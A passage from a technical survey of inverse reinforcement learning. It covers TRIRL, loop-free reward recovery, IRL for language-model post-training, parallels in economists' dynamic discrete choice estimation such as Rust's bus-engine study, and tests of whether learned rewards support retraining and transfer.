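*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Diwan, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRIRL, a method that keeps the policy exactly optimal for its reward without a full search. TRIRL proposes a new reward, improves the policy a little, and then changes the reward to one for which the improved policy is already optimal.

Suppose π_i is optimal for the current reward r_i, with an entropy bonus. Let ρ_i(s, a) measure how often π_i visits each state and action, and ρ_E how often the expert does. The proposed reward is

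r̃ = (1 − α) r_i + α κ log(ρ_E / ρ_i),

where α is a step size and κ sets how much matching the expert matters relative to entropy. The last term is high where the expert goes more often than the learner. The learner then looks for the best policy under r̃ within a trust region, a limit on how far it may move from π_i. This limit acts like a penalty of η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_i, where η measures how strongly the limit binds.

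The penalty contains the term η log π_i, which behaves like an extra reward. Collecting terms shows that the new policy is fully optimal, with no trust region, for the reward

r̃/(1 + η) + η log π_i/(1 + η).

Because π_i is optimal for r_i,

log π_i(a | s) = r_i(s, a) + γE[V_i(s′)] − V_i(s),

where V_i is its soft value function. Over a whole episode the V_i terms cancel except for the one at the starting state, so they do not affect which policy is best. Replacing log π_i with r_i therefore gives an equally good description of what the new policy optimises:

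r_{i+1} = (1 − α′) r_i + α′ κ log(ρ_E / ρ_i), with α′ = α/(1 + η) ≤ α.

This is the proposed update with a smaller step.

In the two-action task, suppose the current reward is zero, the learner takes each action half the time, and the proposed reward is 1 for A and −1 for B. A full policy search would raise the probability of A to 88%. If the trust region has η = 4, the learner stops at 60%. TRIRL then lowers the reward to 0.2 for A and −0.2 for B, which makes this policy optimal. If a method kept the proposed reward instead, its policy would not yet be optimal for that reward.

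The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run π_i and train a classifier to tell it from the expert. The classifier's raw output estimates log(ρ_E / ρ_i).
2. Compute the proposed reward r̃.
3. Improve the policy on r̃ within the trust region and record η.
4. Shrink the reward step to α/(1 + η).

To show that the reward moves in a useful direction, Diwan and colleagues compare the update with the gradient of the dual objective. Up to a positive factor, their inner product is

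KL(ρ_i ‖ ρ̂) + KL(ρ̂ ‖ ρ_i) ≥ 0,

where ρ̂ is an estimate of the visits of the policy that the method is looking for. A favourable direction guarantees improvement only when the step is small enough. The argument also assumes exact values for the visit ratio and for the trust-region policy. In practice, the classifier only estimates the ratio. The main version of TRIRL also enforces the trust region separately in every state and uses the largest η it finds, while the theory uses an average over states.

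The simulated tests covered five MuJoCo locomotion tasks, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot, and a humanoid Unitree G1 that had to walk and run. The G1 learned from motion-capture data without actions. The other tasks had 30 demonstrations each. Every method was tuned separately for each task and run with 20 random seeds.

The reported factor of 2.4 is the ratio of TRIRL's aggregate score (0.79) to GAIL's (0.33). The other four methods in that comparison scored between 0.10 and 0.18. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the normalised results. A simpler version of TRIRL that fixes η in advance scored 0.63, 1.9 times GAIL's score. This version is closer to the theory but did poorly on the G1 tasks.

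TRIRL has a smaller lead in a separate comparison with a newer method, Successor Feature Matching. The reported means, averaged over the five MuJoCo tasks, are 0.90 for TRIRL and 0.64 for Successor Feature Matching, a ratio of 1.4. The paper does not compare TRIRL with PIRO or ML-IRL, so it is unclear which of these methods works best.

The ablations support the explanation for TRIRL's lead. TRIRL performed poorly without the reward correction, and so did GAIL with the same trust-region method. TRIRL also stayed stable with a nearly perfect classifier, which typically makes GAIL fail. TRIRL was moderately slower than GAIL. A million steps on Ant took 71 to 82 seconds, depending on how many past classifiers it stored, compared with 51 seconds for GAIL.

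### Removing the alternation

The link between log π and the reward also suggests a way to avoid alternating. If the expert's policy is optimal for some reward with an entropy bonus, then a good model of that policy contains information about the reward. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) obtains such a model by training a diffusion policy on the demonstrations. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through many small corrections, which estimate the gradient of log π_E with respect to the action. With a uniform reference policy and an entropy weight of 1, this gradient equals the gradient of the expert's soft action values Q.

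The method has three stages, and each runs once:

1. Fit a function Q whose action gradients match those of the diffusion policy and which ranks expert actions above slightly altered ones. Then compute the soft state values V from Q.
2. Estimate an offset b(s) for each state and add it to Q, then fit V again.
3. Compute the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′) and fit a reward network to it.

The second stage is necessary because the gradients show how actions compare within a state but not how states compare with each other. The demonstrations do not determine the offsets b(s) either, so the method chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and give terminal states a value of zero. A different choice would leave the optimal policy unchanged in the same environment, though it could matter if the reward is reused elsewhere.

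In place of a reward-policy loop, the method assumes that:

- The expert is optimal for some reward with an entropy bonus.
- The diffusion policy's gradients are exact.
- The demonstrations contain enough expert actions to determine Q near the expert's behaviour.
- Actions are continuous, since the method needs gradients with respect to them.

The first two assumptions support the result that Q is correct up to the offset. There is no bound on the error in the final reward or on the return of a policy trained on that reward. Results got worse with half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

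On six tasks involving mazes, a simulated kitchen and object manipulation, the method took 0.4 to 1.9 hours, including training the diffusion policy. The fastest alternative took 1.4 to 3.8 hours. The average correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for ML-IRL, the next best method. The method outputs only a reward, so imitating the expert still requires training a policy on it. Chen and colleagues did this with SAC in the mazes and the kitchen, and the reported times appear to exclude that step.

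### Schedules for language models

For language models, a full policy search under every reward would take a lot of compute, and methods that learn rewards from demonstrations either alternate partial updates or learn the reward once. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives a reason to use demonstrations, which is that only some tasks have answers that can be verified objectively.

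*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the alternating approach, which trains the reward to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own text and trains the model to produce text that earns a high reward. The overview partly justifies this by claiming that the regret of behavior cloning grows with the square of the horizon, but Foster and colleagues showed that this is not true in general.

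Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a more specific schedule. They train the reward model, which they call a critic, by itself for 250 steps, then alternate critic steps with policy steps. They reject the full two-level optimisation because it takes too much compute. The critic can score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the end of a solution.

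Fanconi and colleagues compared the method with supervised fine-tuning, the language-model form of cloning, on three models and three sets of questions. The method did better in seven of the nine cases when the best scoring density was chosen for each model and question set. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the Qwen2.5-7B model answered 85.8% correctly with scores only at the end, 38.4% with a score for every token, and 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. With dense scores, such as one per token, the learned reward could rise while accuracy did not. They attribute this to critic errors on individual tokens, which make the reward noisier.

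The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning a reward, because the critic's training uses a signal that fine-tuning does not. The critic's positive examples include the model's own solutions that reach the expert's answer, and its negative examples include solutions that reach a different one. On mathematics problems, labeling solutions this way is close to checking whether the answer is correct.

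Two other methods do not alternate. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) first fine-tunes a model on demonstrations, derives a reward from the result, and trains the model on that reward. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) also starts from a fine-tuned model. It treats the log-probability of each token as a reward plus a difference in state values, the same identity TRIRL uses.

Without discounting, the value terms in this identity cancel over a complete answer, so the answer's log-probability equals its total reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt. If the second stage maximised exactly this reward with the original entropy bonus, the best policy would be the fine-tuned model. Any improvement has to come from a change in the objective or from new data. *Beyond Imitation* changes the objective by measuring the reward relative to a baseline, and *Self-Rewarding PPO* can add new data by training on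 prompts that have no demonstrations.

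## What has economics learned from the same choice?

Since the 1980s, economists have had to decide how fully to solve a decision problem before revising their estimates of its payoffs. This choice arises in dynamic discrete choice estimation, their version of IRL, which infers a decision maker's payoffs from a record of choices over time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of workers choosing between job offers and physicians choosing treatments.

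### One model with two explanations

In a dynamic discrete choice model, a person in state s who takes action a receives r(s, a) + ε(a). The person sees the shocks ε before choosing, but the researcher never does. New shocks arrive every period, so the same person can choose differently in the same state. Entropy-regularised IRL has no shocks, and choices vary because of the entropy bonus.

Kang proves that the two models predict the same behaviour if the entropy bonus has weight 1 and the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution with scale 1 and mean zero. The person picks the action with the largest Q(s, a) + ε, where Q(s, a) is the expected value of action a before its shock ε is added. With Gumbel shocks, the choice probabilities and the expected value of the best option follow the formulas of soft value iteration, so the probability of action a is proportional to exp Q(s,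 a).

In the earlier two-action task, a reward of 0.55 for A and −0.55 for B made the soft policy take A 75% of the time. A person with the same payoffs and Gumbel shocks takes B when B's shock exceeds A's by more than 1.1, which happens 25% of the time. Data on states and actions cannot distinguish a soft policy from choices driven by these shocks.

### Rust's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, he decided whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Operating costs rise with the mileage since the last replacement. Replacing the engine is expensive but resets that mileage to zero. The main analysis used 8,156 monthly observations on 104 buses.

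Without shocks, the best policy would be to replace every engine at a fixed mileage. Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles, so the model must include shocks. A shock might be a failed component or a workshop with no free bay.

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide mileage into 90 bins of 5,000 miles. Use the odometer readings to estimate how often a bus moves up by zero, one or two bins in a month.
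2. Guess the payoff parameters, which are the cost of a replacement and the rate at which operating costs rise with mileage.
3. In the inner loop, solve the decision problem for this guess by finding the value function that satisfies the soft Bellman equation in every bin.
4. Compute the probability of each decision Zurcher actually made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the guess.
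5. In the outer loop, change the guess to raise the likelihood and return to step 3. Stop when no change helps.

This is outer-loop selection, with the same two loops as maximum entropy IRL.

The inner loop can be slow because ordinary value iteration multiplies the error by the discount factor on each pass. With Rust's monthly discount factor of 0.9999, value iteration takes about 23,000 passes to make the error ten times smaller. The Newton–Kantorovich method, which uses the slope of the Bellman equation to jump close to the solution, needed only two iterations. These took about one of the four minutes needed for each evaluation of the likelihood on an IBM PC.

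For the 37 buses built in 1975, the estimated replacement cost was 10.08, in units set by the size of the shocks. The actual cost was $7,513, so one unit is worth about $746. At that rate, monthly operating costs rise by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. For the newer buses, Rust reports a rise of $3.75, although the published estimates imply about $3.90. Either way, the faster rise helps explain why Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines 57,600 miles sooner on average, even though each replacement cost about 25% more.

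### Estimating the policy first

In 1993, Hotz and Miller proposed a method that avoids the inner loop. It starts from the conditional choice probabilities, which are the frequencies of each action in each state. Because these probabilities are proportional to exp Q, the log of the ratio between two actions' probabilities is the difference between their Q values. Researchers can therefore estimate from the data how much better one action is than another without first solving the decision problem.

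The bus problem is especially convenient, because the value of replacing an engine is the same at every mileage. The value of being at mileage x is

V(x) = Q(replace) − log P(replace | x).

Suppose Zurcher replaces 1% of engines a month at one mileage and 4% at a higher one. The value at the higher mileage is then lower by log 4 = 1.39 units, or about $1,030 on the scale for the 1975 buses. Once the researcher knows the values, the Bellman equation gives the payoffs.

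The first step is behavioural cloning, and the accuracy of the method depends on the accuracy of the cloned policy. Rust had few observations above 300,000 miles, so the raw replacement frequency in a bin there could be 0 or 1 depending on a single bus, and the logarithm of 0 is not finite. Zeng, Hong and Garcia (2024), in *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space*, warn that two-step estimates can be substantially biased when the first step estimates the policy poorly.

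### Constrained optimisation and the dispute over speed

Su and Judd (2012), in *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models*, remove the nesting. Their method treats the payoff parameters and the value function as unknowns in a single problem, and maximises the likelihood subject to the Bellman equation. The equation has to hold only at the final answer, so the computer does not have to solve the decision problem exactly for poor guesses. They show that the method gives the same estimates as the nested algorithm, and in their simulations of the bus problem it was up to a thousand times faster.

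Rust and four other economists disputed the speed comparison in a comment also titled *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models* (Iskhakov, Lee and colleagues, 2015). They point out that Su and Judd had timed a nested algorithm that used only ordinary value iteration. At a discount factor of 0.995, this version needed nearly 750,000 inner iterations per estimate, while Rust's original combination of value iteration and Newton steps needed about 200.

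They repeated the comparison with 250 simulated datasets and five starting points for each. Both methods took less than a tenth of a second per estimate. The nested algorithm converged in all 1,250 runs at every discount factor, while constrained optimisation converged in 1,206 to 1,250 runs, depending on the discount factor. The nested algorithm was also faster on large datasets. Their fitted trends imply that it would take about 1.2 seconds on a million observations, compared with about 16 seconds for constrained optimisation. They still recommend constrained optimisation for smaller problems because it is easier to program.

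The dispute shows that comparisons between loops can mislead, because most of the thousandfold difference came from the solver inside the inner loop rather than from the nesting.

### When the inner loop stops too early

An inner loop that stops early can also give wrong estimates. *Improving the Numerical Performance of Static and Dynamic Aggregate Discrete Choice* (Dubé, Fox and Su, 2012) studied this in a model of consumer demand. The inner loop in that model finds each product's unobserved appeal by matching predicted market shares to actual ones, rather than searching for a policy. The outer loop then adjusts the parameters that describe consumers' tastes.

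The inner loop stops when two successive answers differ by less than a tolerance. If each pass multiplies the error by at most L, the remaining error can be as large as L/(1 − L) times the last change, or 99 times for L = 0.99. The same bound applies to value iteration, where L is the discount factor. With Rust's discount factor of 0.9999 and a tolerance of one millionth, the remaining error could be about 0.01.

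This error makes the outer loop's objective and its slope inaccurate, so the optimiser may never find a point where the slope is close enough to zero. A researcher may respond by loosening the outer tolerance too. The optimiser then reports success at a point that is not an optimum.

Dubé and colleagues tested three settings, with 100 starting points on one simulated dataset and 50 on a breakfast cereal dataset. The table gives the share of runs reported as converged and the average own-price elasticity, which is the percentage change in a product's sales when its price rises by 1%. The true average elasticity in the simulated data was −5.68.

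| Inner tolerance | Outer tolerance | Simulated: converged | Simulated: elasticity | Cereals: converged | Cereals: elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 0% | −7.24 | 0% | −3.82 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 54% | −7.49 | 76% | −3.69 |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 95% | −5.77 | 100% | −7.43 |

The second row is the most worrying because the elasticities in the cereal data had a standard deviation of only 0.07 across starting points, so a researcher who tried several would have got nearly the same wrong answer each time. A tight inner loop was not enough either, since an outer search that did not use slopes missed the optimum from all 50 starting points with the same inner tolerance of 10⁻¹⁴.

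Dubé and colleagues prefer constrained optimisation, which has no inner-loop error to pass on to the outer loop. In their simulations, it took about as long as the nested method when the nested method's inner loop converged quickly. When the inner loop converged slowly, the nested method took five hours and constrained optimisation took 12 minutes.

Defenders of the nested method have replied on both accuracy and speed, but neither reply defends loose tolerances. Dubé and colleagues' bound on the error in the estimates is proportional to the square root of the inner tolerance. An objective is nearly flat around its optimum, so an error of 10⁻⁴ in the objective could allow an error of about 10⁻² in a parameter. Lee and Seo (2016), in *Revisiting the nested fixed-point algorithm in BLP random coefficients demand estimation*, derive a bound proportional to the tolerance itself, under their own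 assumptions. Reynaerts, Varadhan and Nash, in *Enhancing the Convergence Properties of the BLP (1995) Contraction Mapping*, keep the tolerance at 10⁻¹⁴ and speed up the inner loop.

These results do not contradict the dual proof, which holds despite small errors in the inner loop but concerns only the return. Economists want to estimate the parameters, and quite different parameters can fit the data almost equally well.

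### Swapping the loops

Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed in 2002 to swap the two loops. Their method starts from estimated choice probabilities, as Hotz and Miller's does, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the choice probabilities fixed and find the payoff parameters that best explain the data.
2. Use those parameters to update the choice probabilities once.

The payoffs are now fully fitted before each small change in the policy. Guan and colleagues' version of GAIL follows the same order. Both differ from stage-by-stage selection because each of their updates covers all time steps.

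*Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2019) reports that swapping reliably reaches the maximum likelihood estimate when there is a single decision maker. As in the argument for dual ascent's gradient, a small error in an optimal policy has no first-order effect on the policy's value, so the error hardly affects the next update.

In a game, a firm's payoff also depends on what its rivals do, so an error in the rivals' choice probabilities does have a first-order effect. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) extended the method to games. In a comment on that paper, Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010) constructed an example where the extended method gives the wrong answer.

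In each period of their example, two firms decide whether to be active. If both are active, each firm's payoff changes by θ, which is between −10 and −1. The private shocks are nearly uniform, so a firm that expects its rival to be active with probability P is itself active with probability about 1 + θP. When θ = −2, each firm is active a third of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. If a firm overestimates its rival's probability by 0.01, its own probability falls by 0.02, so each response doubles the error.

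Suppose the true θ is −2 and the firms happen to be active in 33% and 34% of the observed periods. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's formulas then give successive estimates of θ of about −1.98, −1.98, −1.97, −1.92, −1.78, −1.51, −1.25 and −1.10, which continue towards −1. The first estimate is nearly right, and further iterations make it worse.

In this example, the iterations always converge to θ = −1, whatever the true value is. More data do not help, because the method succeeds only if the two observed frequencies are exactly equal, which becomes less likely as the sample grows. Different starting points can lead to two different sets of choice probabilities, but both give θ = −1, so a researcher could easily conclude that the estimate was reliable. In a richer simulated game of market entry, the method converged to the wrong value in three of five equilibria.

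The method fails only in some games. If θ is between −1 and 0, errors shrink and the method finds the true value. Aguirregabiria and Mira had also defined their estimator as the best of all the points where the iterations could settle, and that estimator is consistent. But in the games where the method fails, the iterations move away from the correct point, so they cannot be used to find it.

*Sequential algorithm for structural estimations with equilibrium constraints* (Fukasawa, 2026) studies algorithms in which small errors again have no first-order effect on the next update. In large samples, these algorithms converge quickly from a nearby starting point, and a single iteration is enough for an efficient estimate if the starting estimate is consistent.

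### What carries over to imitation

The results for a single decision maker are the most relevant to IRL, which usually has one expert. They support outer-loop selection with an accurate inner solution and show that partial policy updates can also work. They provide no evidence on stage-by-stage selection, because all these methods estimate one set of payoff parameters that applies in every period.

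Economists also usually know the transition model or estimate it separately. The inner loop can then compute values for every state, including states the decision maker never visited, so it needs neither exploration nor expert resets. The drawbacks are the computation required and any error in the transition model. Rust needed 90 bins for one variable. With 90 bins each, three variables would need 729,000 states and six about 530 billion. Constrained optimisation does not avoid this growth, because it needs a Bellman constraint for every state. Zeng and colleagues developed their single-loop method for such large problems.

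The largest difference is what the estimates are for. Economists want to predict what people would do if conditions changed, such as how many engines Zurcher would buy at another price. Rust compared the forward-looking model with one in which Zurcher ignores the future. For the 1975 buses, the forward-looking model fitted only slightly better (p = 0.053 by Rust's calculation). Both models predicted the same demand at the actual parts price of $4,343, but the model that ignores the future predicted much higher demand at low prices and much lower demand at high ones.

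The models' predictions also differed for old engines. At 450,000 miles, the forward-looking model gave a monthly replacement rate of about 7%, compared with 23% for the other. Rust showed Zurcher several curves of replacement rate against mileage and asked which best described his decisions. Zurcher chose those that levelled off at 7% or 8%.

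## Does the learned reward reproduce the expert when a new policy is trained on it?

Rust's two models of Zurcher fitted the bus records almost equally well but predicted different demand at other prices. A learned reward can have the same weakness, and most of the guarantees so far do not rule it out because they concern the policy an algorithm returns rather than the reward. Researchers test the reward in two ways. In a retraining test, they freeze the final reward and train a new, randomly initialised policy on it in the same environment. In a transfer test, they train the new policy in an environment with different dynamics, starting points or goals.

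### Why a good policy can come with a poor reward

In an alternating game, the reward player is trained to distinguish the expert from the current learner. Once the learner behaves like the expert, there are no differences left to detect, so GAIL's final reward in the two-action task was the same for both actions. The original learner had matched the expert by training on a series of rewards, but a new learner trains only on the last one.

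A new learner also starts with a nearly random policy, so it visits states that the expert and the trained learner avoid. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *EvIL* that the classifier may no longer give the signals it gave earlier policies, or may assign a high value to a state the trained learner never visited.

Stage-by-stage selection also produces a separate reward for each time step instead of a single reward for the task. In the corridor, suppose the reward player can blend r and −r. Going up is better than going straight under r, and going down is better under −r. Going straight at step 1 is therefore a best response only to an equal blend, which is zero everywhere. Training a new learner on that reward would not favor going straight over any other action. Averaging the T rewards does not help in general, because MMDP chose each one for a single decision with particular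 later policies already fixed.

Outer-loop selection produces a sequence of rewards, each covering the whole episode. If a reward has only one optimal policy, a new policy trained on it will match the one from that round, so the last reward is only as good as the last policy. In the Forked Tree run with shrinking steps, a new learner trained on the reward from round 10,001 would go to the centre and then right, for a true return of zero. Entropy-regularised dual ascent can instead converge to a single reward, as it did in the two-action task, where θ approached 0.55.

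### When retraining must match the expert

With an entropy bonus, each reward has a single optimal policy. Training a new policy on the learned reward in the same environment therefore reproduces the expert if the original run's final policy was optimal for that reward and matched the expert. GAIL can end with a policy that matches the expert but is not optimal for its reward. In dual ascent, each policy is optimal for its reward, and although the early policies do not yet match the expert, the policy at convergence does.

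To reproduce the expert, the new learner needs the same entropy bonus as the old one. Without it, a new learner trained on dual ascent's final reward in the two-action task would always take A.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that allows for error. Suppose the expert is within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. Their bounds imply that the retrained policy is then within

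ε̂ / (ησ)

of optimal under the true reward, where both returns include the entropy bonus. The constant η depends on how strongly the bonus curves the objective, and σ on how much a change in the reward changes behaviour. The argument has two steps. If the expert is nearly optimal under the learned reward, that reward must be close to the true one, apart from differences that never affect behaviour in this environment. Rewards that are close in this sense then have optimal policies with nearly the same return.

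Their algorithm is an outer-loop method that returns the average of its rewards. With one expert, it needs on the order of 1/ε̂² rounds and, up to logarithmic factors, as many demonstrations. The theory assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency. The constants can be enormous. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and an entropy weight of 1, one factor in 1/(ησ) is e²⁰, or about 485 million. A bonus based on Tsallis entropy avoids this exponential factor.

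Sapora and colleagues use "primal" for methods such as GAIL, which take small steps on both the reward and the policy. They argue that these methods lack the retraining guarantee of dual methods. They pose as an open question how to ensure that a primal method's final reward "permits effective (even if not efficient) retraining from scratch".

A full policy search under each reward only ensures that retraining reproduces that round's policy, which may be a poor one. Small policy steps can also yield a reward that works for retraining, as Renard and colleagues show with a single-loop method for small problems with linear rewards. It remains unknown whether this holds for the neural-network rewards that most primal methods use.

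### Retraining in the same environment

*EvIL* tests retraining on simulated locomotion tasks with 100 expert trajectories and five random seeds. The baseline is an improved version of GAIL whose classifier takes only states as input. A new policy trained on the baseline's final reward earned a negative return on Ant. On Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, the new policies stopped improving before they reached the expert's level.

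Sapora and colleagues propose three main changes, which they call IRL++:

- The classifier trains on trajectories from all past policies, not just the latest one.
- Five classifiers train on data from five different learners, and the reward is the average of their outputs.
- The learner's policy occasionally starts again from random values, less and less often as training goes on.

The resets make the reward useful to an untrained policy and bring the method closer to a dual method early in training. Retraining on the IRL++ reward gave much better policies, although it was slow on Walker and Ant.

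An ablation measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on states the learner visited. With five learners, the correlation was 0.14 for the baseline, 0.43 with the trajectory buffer alone, 0.63 with resets alone and 0.67 with all the changes. Removing the resets from the full method lowered it to 0.25. A larger reward network did not help, so the baseline's problem was probably not a lack of capacity. Correlation is an imperfect measure, though, because quite different rewards can have the same optimal policy.

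The full EvIL method also aims to speed up retraining by adding a shaping term Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Like the value terms in TRIRL's reward correction, these terms cancel over an episode once the last step is adjusted, but they can give the learner early feedback on its progress. If Φ is the optimal value function and the environment is deterministic, the learner only has to look one step ahead.

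EvIL finds Φ by evolution. In each generation, it trains a new policy with each of 64 variants and favours the variants under which the policy learns fastest. Over 300 generations, this takes 19,200 partial training runs, so the method is practical only with a fast simulator. The retrained policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points above the baseline.

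An earlier paper had found the same gap between policies and rewards. Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, used a task where a point has to reach the centre of a plane in five steps. They gave each method four demonstrations, then trained new policies on the learned rewards for 5 million steps. The table shows the average distance from the goal at the end, over three seeds:

| Method | Policy from the original run | Retrained, same starts | Retrained, new starts |
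|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 | 1.60 |
| Exact maximum entropy | None | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) is related to GAIL but designed to recover a reward, and guided cost learning is a sampling-based form of maximum entropy IRL. Guided cost learning produced the best policy in the original run and the worst one after retraining. AIRL's reward was mainly slow to train on. After 15 million steps, a policy trained on it from the new starting points also came within 0.08 of the goal.

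*Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides a more recent test on harder tasks. In theory, every TRIRL policy is optimal for its corrected reward, so retraining should lose nothing. Diwan and colleagues tested a version whose reward is linear in learned features, and retrained with new seeds. The scores are normalised so that higher is better:

| Task | TRIRL, original | TRIRL, retrained | AIRL, original | AIRL, retrained |
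|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Ant | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.12 |

On Hopper, AIRL learned a better policy than TRIRL but a worse reward. TRIRL's scores also fell when a new policy was trained on its reward, by 5% in the maze and up to 31% on Ant. These drops suggest that its guarantee holds only approximately when neural networks estimate the reward and the policy. A third method, NEAR, fixes its reward before it trains a policy, so its original and retrained scores are the same, ranging from 0.09 to 0.46.

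In most settings of the maze and kitchen tasks, policies trained on rewards from Chen and colleagues' loop-free method had the best or nearly the best final performance.

### Transfer to new goals and dynamics

BC-IRL addresses transfer by training the reward so that a policy updated on it matches the expert. In each round, the policy takes one step to improve under the current reward. The algorithm then measures how well the updated policy predicts the expert's actions and backpropagates the error through the policy update to adjust the reward. Because the policy carries over from round to round, the algorithm does not directly check whether the final reward can train a new policy from scratch.

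Szot and colleagues tested learned rewards on a simulated robot arm, using 100 demonstrations of reaching for goals inside a 20-centimetre cube. When they widened the cube to 55 centimetres, new policies trained on BC-IRL's reward succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for AIRL's reward. The cloned policy and GAIL's policy, reused without further training, succeeded 35% and 37% of the time. This comparison favours the learned rewards because only the new policies were trained on the wider set of goals, yet those trained on AIRL's reward did no better than the reused policies.

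*EvIL* changes the dynamics instead. In one test the simulator replaced 5% of the agent's actions with random ones, and in another it varied the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges. IRL++ transferred better than cloning in both, and the evolved shaping term improved the results further, even though EvIL had evolved it in the original environment.

For TRIRL, Diwan and colleagues flipped the point maze, shortened and disabled the ant's front legs, and ran HalfCheetah against a wind of 5 metres per second or under Martian gravity:

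| Changed environment | TRIRL | AIRL | NEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped maze | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Ant with disabled legs | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| HalfCheetah in wind | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| HalfCheetah, Martian gravity | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.06 |

TRIRL scored highest in every case, but the drop under Martian gravity shows that transfer depends on the kind of change. Both TRIRL and AIRL scored higher on the disabled ant than when retrained on the normal one, so scores may not be on the same scale across environments.

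### What unlimited demonstrations leave undetermined

Some errors in a learned reward would remain even if the learner knew the expert's policy exactly. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards that fit a given policy π with an entropy bonus of weight λ. One can pick any number v(s) for each state, and the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

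makes π optimal, with v as its value function. With 20 states and 5 actions, the reward consists of 100 numbers. The policy determines only 80, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 20 are free, one for each state.

The v terms cancel in the original environment but not when the dynamics change, because the expectation E[v(s′)] uses the original transition probabilities.

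Setting v to zero gives the reward λ log π(a | s), which passes the retraining test perfectly. But its soft value is zero in every state under any dynamics, so the best policy in a new environment is still π, and transferring this reward is no better than transferring a cloned policy. Diwan and colleagues make a similar criticism of AIRL, whose reward is mixed up with the log-probabilities of the learned policy.

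A reward that may change at every time step leaves even more freedom, because v can then take a different value for each state at each step. Requiring one reward for the whole episode can remove this freedom. If the terminal reward is known, the expert's choices at the last step show how the immediate rewards of different actions compare. Choices at earlier steps also reflect the value of the next states. Cao and colleagues prove that these choices determine the reward up to a constant if the expert's policy takes the deadline into account and the agent's actions can lead it through sufficiently varied states. Outer-loop selection may therefore be better for recovering the reward, since stage-by-stage selection does not require the reward to be the same at every stage.

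Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the optimal policy when every episode has the same length. If an episode can end early, as when a robot falls, a positive constant favors staying upright and a negative one favors falling.

Without an entropy bonus, an expert's behaviour reveals less about its reward. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish between ambiguities that no experiment can remove and those that a new environment can. The first kind arises because multiplying a reward by a positive number never changes which policies are optimal, and a reward of zero fits any behaviour. The second kind arises when, for example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y, which lies on one of its shortest paths. Observing the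 agent in a maze with different walls can show which explanation is right.

### Observing the expert in several environments

Cao and colleagues show that if two entropy-regularised experts share a reward and their environments or discount factors differ enough, their policies determine that reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies this setting, where a matrix rank test shows whether two environments differ enough.

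The rank test assumes that the experts' policies are known exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how it can mislead when they are known only approximately. Their example uses two environments, each with a good state that earns 1 per step and a bad state that earns nothing. In the first, actions don't affect where the agent goes, so its behaviour cannot reveal which state it prefers. In the second, one action in the bad state has a slight effect. The two environments pass the test, but a reward with the opposite sign still fits both experts almost perfectly.

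Now suppose that in a third environment the agent can choose whether to stay in the bad state, and can never leave the good one. An agent trained on the reversed reward mostly stays in the bad state. It loses 4.81 on average, from a best possible value of about 16.2 including the entropy bonus. (The printed transition rule refers to the other state, but the version described here gives the reported loss.)

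They therefore measure how different the environments are. Each environment hides certain changes to the reward, and these changes form a subspace. All the subspaces contain the constant shifts. The second principal angle, θ, is the smallest angle between two of them once the shared constant direction is set aside. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions the retrained policy loses at most

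ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2)).

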